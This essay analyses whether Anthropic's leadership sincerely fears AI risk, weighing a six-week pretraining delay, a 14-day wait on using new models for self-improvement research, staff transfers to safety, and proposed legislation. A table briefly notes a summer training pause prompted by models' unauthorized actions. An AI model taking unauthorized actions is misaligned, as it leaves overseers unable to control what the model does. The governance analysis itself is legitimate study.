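Anthropic began carrying out its own first step in October, when it agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices. This was a risk for the company, because an evaluator with employee-like access might find something embarrassing. In November, METR reported that help from AI was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast, a finding that could alarm regulators but please investors.

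Anthropic's prospectus of October 26 gave investors little reason to expect more. Mowshowitz took it to mean that the company would accept evaluators, but would accept other pacing only if it applied to the whole industry. He also concluded that recursive self-improvement was the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company expected to lose to its rivals without it. An executive could sign such a document whether she thought her firm lowered the risk or thought the risk was imaginary.

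The company went public in November. Because a listing raises money, all five explanations are consistent with it. But it also made it possible to test whether Amodei would still be interested in slowing down after the shares were sold.

### What Anthropic delayed on November 30

Less than two weeks after the listing, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and announced two steps Anthropic was taking alone. It had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

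Accounts of the delay differ. Pretraining of the next model may begin in January, and the finished model will come later, but Constantin's headline gives January as the date for the model itself. The paragraph of Amodei's essay quoted in StanislavKrym (2026) is about one model, and Anthropic's other research went on. That post's title, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, could suggest that Anthropic stopped all pretraining. This delay is also easy to confuse with two others.

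| What Anthropic held back | When | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training of unreleased models | Several weeks in the summer | Models' unauthorized actions |
| General release of new frontier models | Autumn, until its filters against misuse improve | Misuse by customers |
| Pretraining of its next model | November to January at the earliest | Better security and alignment |

Amodei said that no incident or credible suspicion of one caused the pretraining delay. This makes the delay better evidence that Anthropic's leaders are worried than the summer's pause, because a company with no incident to respond to has less reason to stop if its leaders aren't worried. He said Anthropic mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers someone would need to copy it. He added that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

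Anthropic was also moving technical staff from its core capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards work. Constantin reports that dozens had already moved and over 100 more were following, including several of the most senior capabilities leads. The company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

### How much the delay cost

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in about $7.8 billion in six weeks. If launching its next model six weeks late cost a tenth of that, it would lose roughly $780 million.

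But Anthropic may have given up much less by delaying. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on the later stages of training anyway. METR's evaluators could help settle this if they can see the training schedule as it stood in October. Another commenter noted that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about as much that autumn, so Anthropic lost less of its lead than the six-week delay suggests.

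Investors didn't appear to expect the announcement to cost the company much. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that the shares rose about 8 percent in early trading that day, after dipping below the offer price the week before. Many things move a share price, so the rise doesn't show that the delay cost nothing, but it does make it harder to argue that Amodei knowingly sacrificed a large part of the company's value.

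The 14-day wait probably slows Anthropic's research only a little. If Anthropic produced a model that advanced the frontier every 90 days, it would have to do its research with older models about one day in six. Amodei recommended that legislation require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which on the same schedule would keep the newest model out of research for between two thirds and all of the time. A leader who thinks her firm lowers the risk would ask much more of everyone than she does when her firm acts alone, but so would a leader who doesn't believe in the risk and expects the law to fail.

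### The acts compared

| Act | Cost | Who could profit | Explanations it favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer pauses | High | The companies, by avoiding more break-ins | None |
| Amodei's September proposal | Low | Anthropic, by keeping its lead | Firm lowers the risk, slightly |
| Endorsements by Musk, Altman and Hassabis | Almost none | Companies behind Anthropic | None |
| OpenAI's postponed listing | Unclear | OpenAI, in poor markets | None clearly |
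| Outside evaluators at Anthropic | Moderate | Anthropic, through its reputation | Any but disbelief, slightly |
| Outside evaluators at OpenAI | Lower | OpenAI, through its reputation | Any but disbelief, very slightly |
| Anthropic's listing | None | Founders, staff and investors | None |
| Six-week pretraining delay | Unclear, possibly large | Rivals | Firm lowers the risk; gains worth the risk |
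| 14-day wait | Low | Rivals | The same two, slightly |
| Moving over 100 staff to safety | Fairly high | Customers, through more reliable products | The same two |

The pretraining delay and the transfer of staff are the strongest evidence. Both went beyond what Anthropic had committed to in September and what Mowshowitz found in its filing. A leader who was content to use the need for coordination as an excuse could have kept doing so. The delay also counts against the idea that Amodei is powerless. He or his co-founders can evidently hold up a large training run for weeks, although this doesn't show that they could stop permanently.

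The timing counts against the theory that he wanted a slowdown only to sell shares, because he was still paying for one after the sale. This evidence isn't conclusive, since the founders still hold shares and Anthropic will want customers, recruits and friendly regulators for years. It was also convenient to announce the delay after investors had bought shares, if the news might have put them off.

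For the delay and the staff transfer together, a likelihood ratio of about two is easier to defend than one of ten, because their cost is so uncertain and Anthropic has so much to gain from a reputation for care. A ratio of two would move someone from even odds to 67 percent confidence that Amodei sincerely sees a serious risk. That change is modest, even though these were the most informative actions any of the four companies took that autumn.

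### Limits that would bind Anthropic

In the same essay, Amodei asked Congress for a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing. Some of it would restrict Anthropic at least as much as its rivals. The waiting period would apply to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so it might slow whichever company was ahead the most. Karpf had objected in September that a uniform slowdown protects the leader, but this part of the proposal may do the opposite.

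Sacks had also accused the companies of wanting an approval process in place of product liability, but Amodei asked for both. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei wrote that regulation should not weaken existing liability, that complying with the rules should not protect companies from lawsuits, and that states should be free to go further than Congress in most areas. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes Anthropic, strongly agreed with him on liability and state regulation.

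This position doesn't fit the theory that Anthropic warns about catastrophe to win rules that protect it. But the position is only a proposal, and a company can ask for strict terms in an essay and bargain for looser ones in private. The requests Anthropic's lobbyists make while Congress drafts a bill would be better evidence than anything Amodei publishes.

### Critics who call the steps trivial

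In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates how much time the new measures would gain. The median estimate is that the pretraining delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The gain is presumably small because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. The waiting periods gain more time, provided that companies keep to them throughout the period when AI is speeding up its own development.

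| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland considers the measures a step in the right direction but wants American companies to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. He thinks making the risk very small would require slowing down for many years, far longer than America's lead allows.

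Lifland's 2 to 3 days is an estimate of how much safer the delay makes the world, while Amodei's six weeks describes how it affects Anthropic's place in the race. A delay can hurt a company and still do little for safety, so an observer judging Amodei's sincerity needs to know what he expected on both counts. If he thought the delay would gain only 2 or 3 days, he may have accepted it mainly for reputation.

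Even a delay of a few days could be worthwhile, though. Suppose that safety research cuts a 25 percent risk by a tenth each year, as in one of Bostrom's examples. Delaying the whole field by two and a half days would then lower the risk by about 0.02 percentage points, or 1.4 million expected deaths. Six weeks would lower it by 0.3 points, or about 24 million. Someone who believed these numbers should want to delay for much longer than six weeks, unless rivals would use the time to overtake. So the small size of Anthropic's delay suggests that Amodei's estimate is lower than 25 percent, that he gives a great deal of weight to what rivals would do, or that he cares more than he says about winning, but we can't tell which from the delay alone.

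### Critics who call them self-serving

People questioned Anthropic's motives before either essay appeared. When two of its staff raised the idea of a global pause in June, the AI researcher Gary Marcus called it a "cost-free piece of rhetoric" that was "perfectly timed for the IPO", according to The Executive Brief. He was probably right that raising the idea required no sacrifice. His objection is much weaker against November's measures, which came after the share sale and required at least some sacrifice.

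One commenter on StanislavKrym's post defended Amodei by arguing that faking a pause now would sacrifice Anthropic's credibility for little gain. The commenter therefore doesn't expect Amodei to do it unless superintelligence is only months away. If that is right, an executive who intended to race at the end would behave as well until then as one who never intended to. Good conduct in 2026 would then be weak evidence about what Anthropic will do when the stakes are highest, which is also when Alexander's fallback plan requires the leading companies to give up their lead.

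Mowshowitz adds that circumstances sometimes force Anthropic into the right decision, or the wrong one, in ways that outsiders can't see. For example, if Anthropic's security had been too weak to train a more powerful model safely, even a purely commercial company in its position might have waited for fear of theft.

### What January could add

Anthropic has promised to extend the delay if its safety and security work isn't good enough by January. If pretraining starts on time, observers will learn little, because a sincere company that had finished the work and an insincere one that hadn't would both start then. Amodei has described the requirement only as a higher standard than Anthropic had before. If he published the standard in advance and let METR say whether the company had met it, starting before meeting it would be much harder to excuse.

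An extension would be more informative. Suppose a sincere leader has a 20 percent chance of extending the delay and an insincere one has a 5 percent chance. The likelihood ratio is four, so someone who was 67 percent confident in Amodei's sincerity after November should be about 89 percent confident after an extension. The second delay might not be independent of the first, but it would be easier to judge how much Anthropic was giving up, because by then the company would have had time to finish whatever else its computers were doing.
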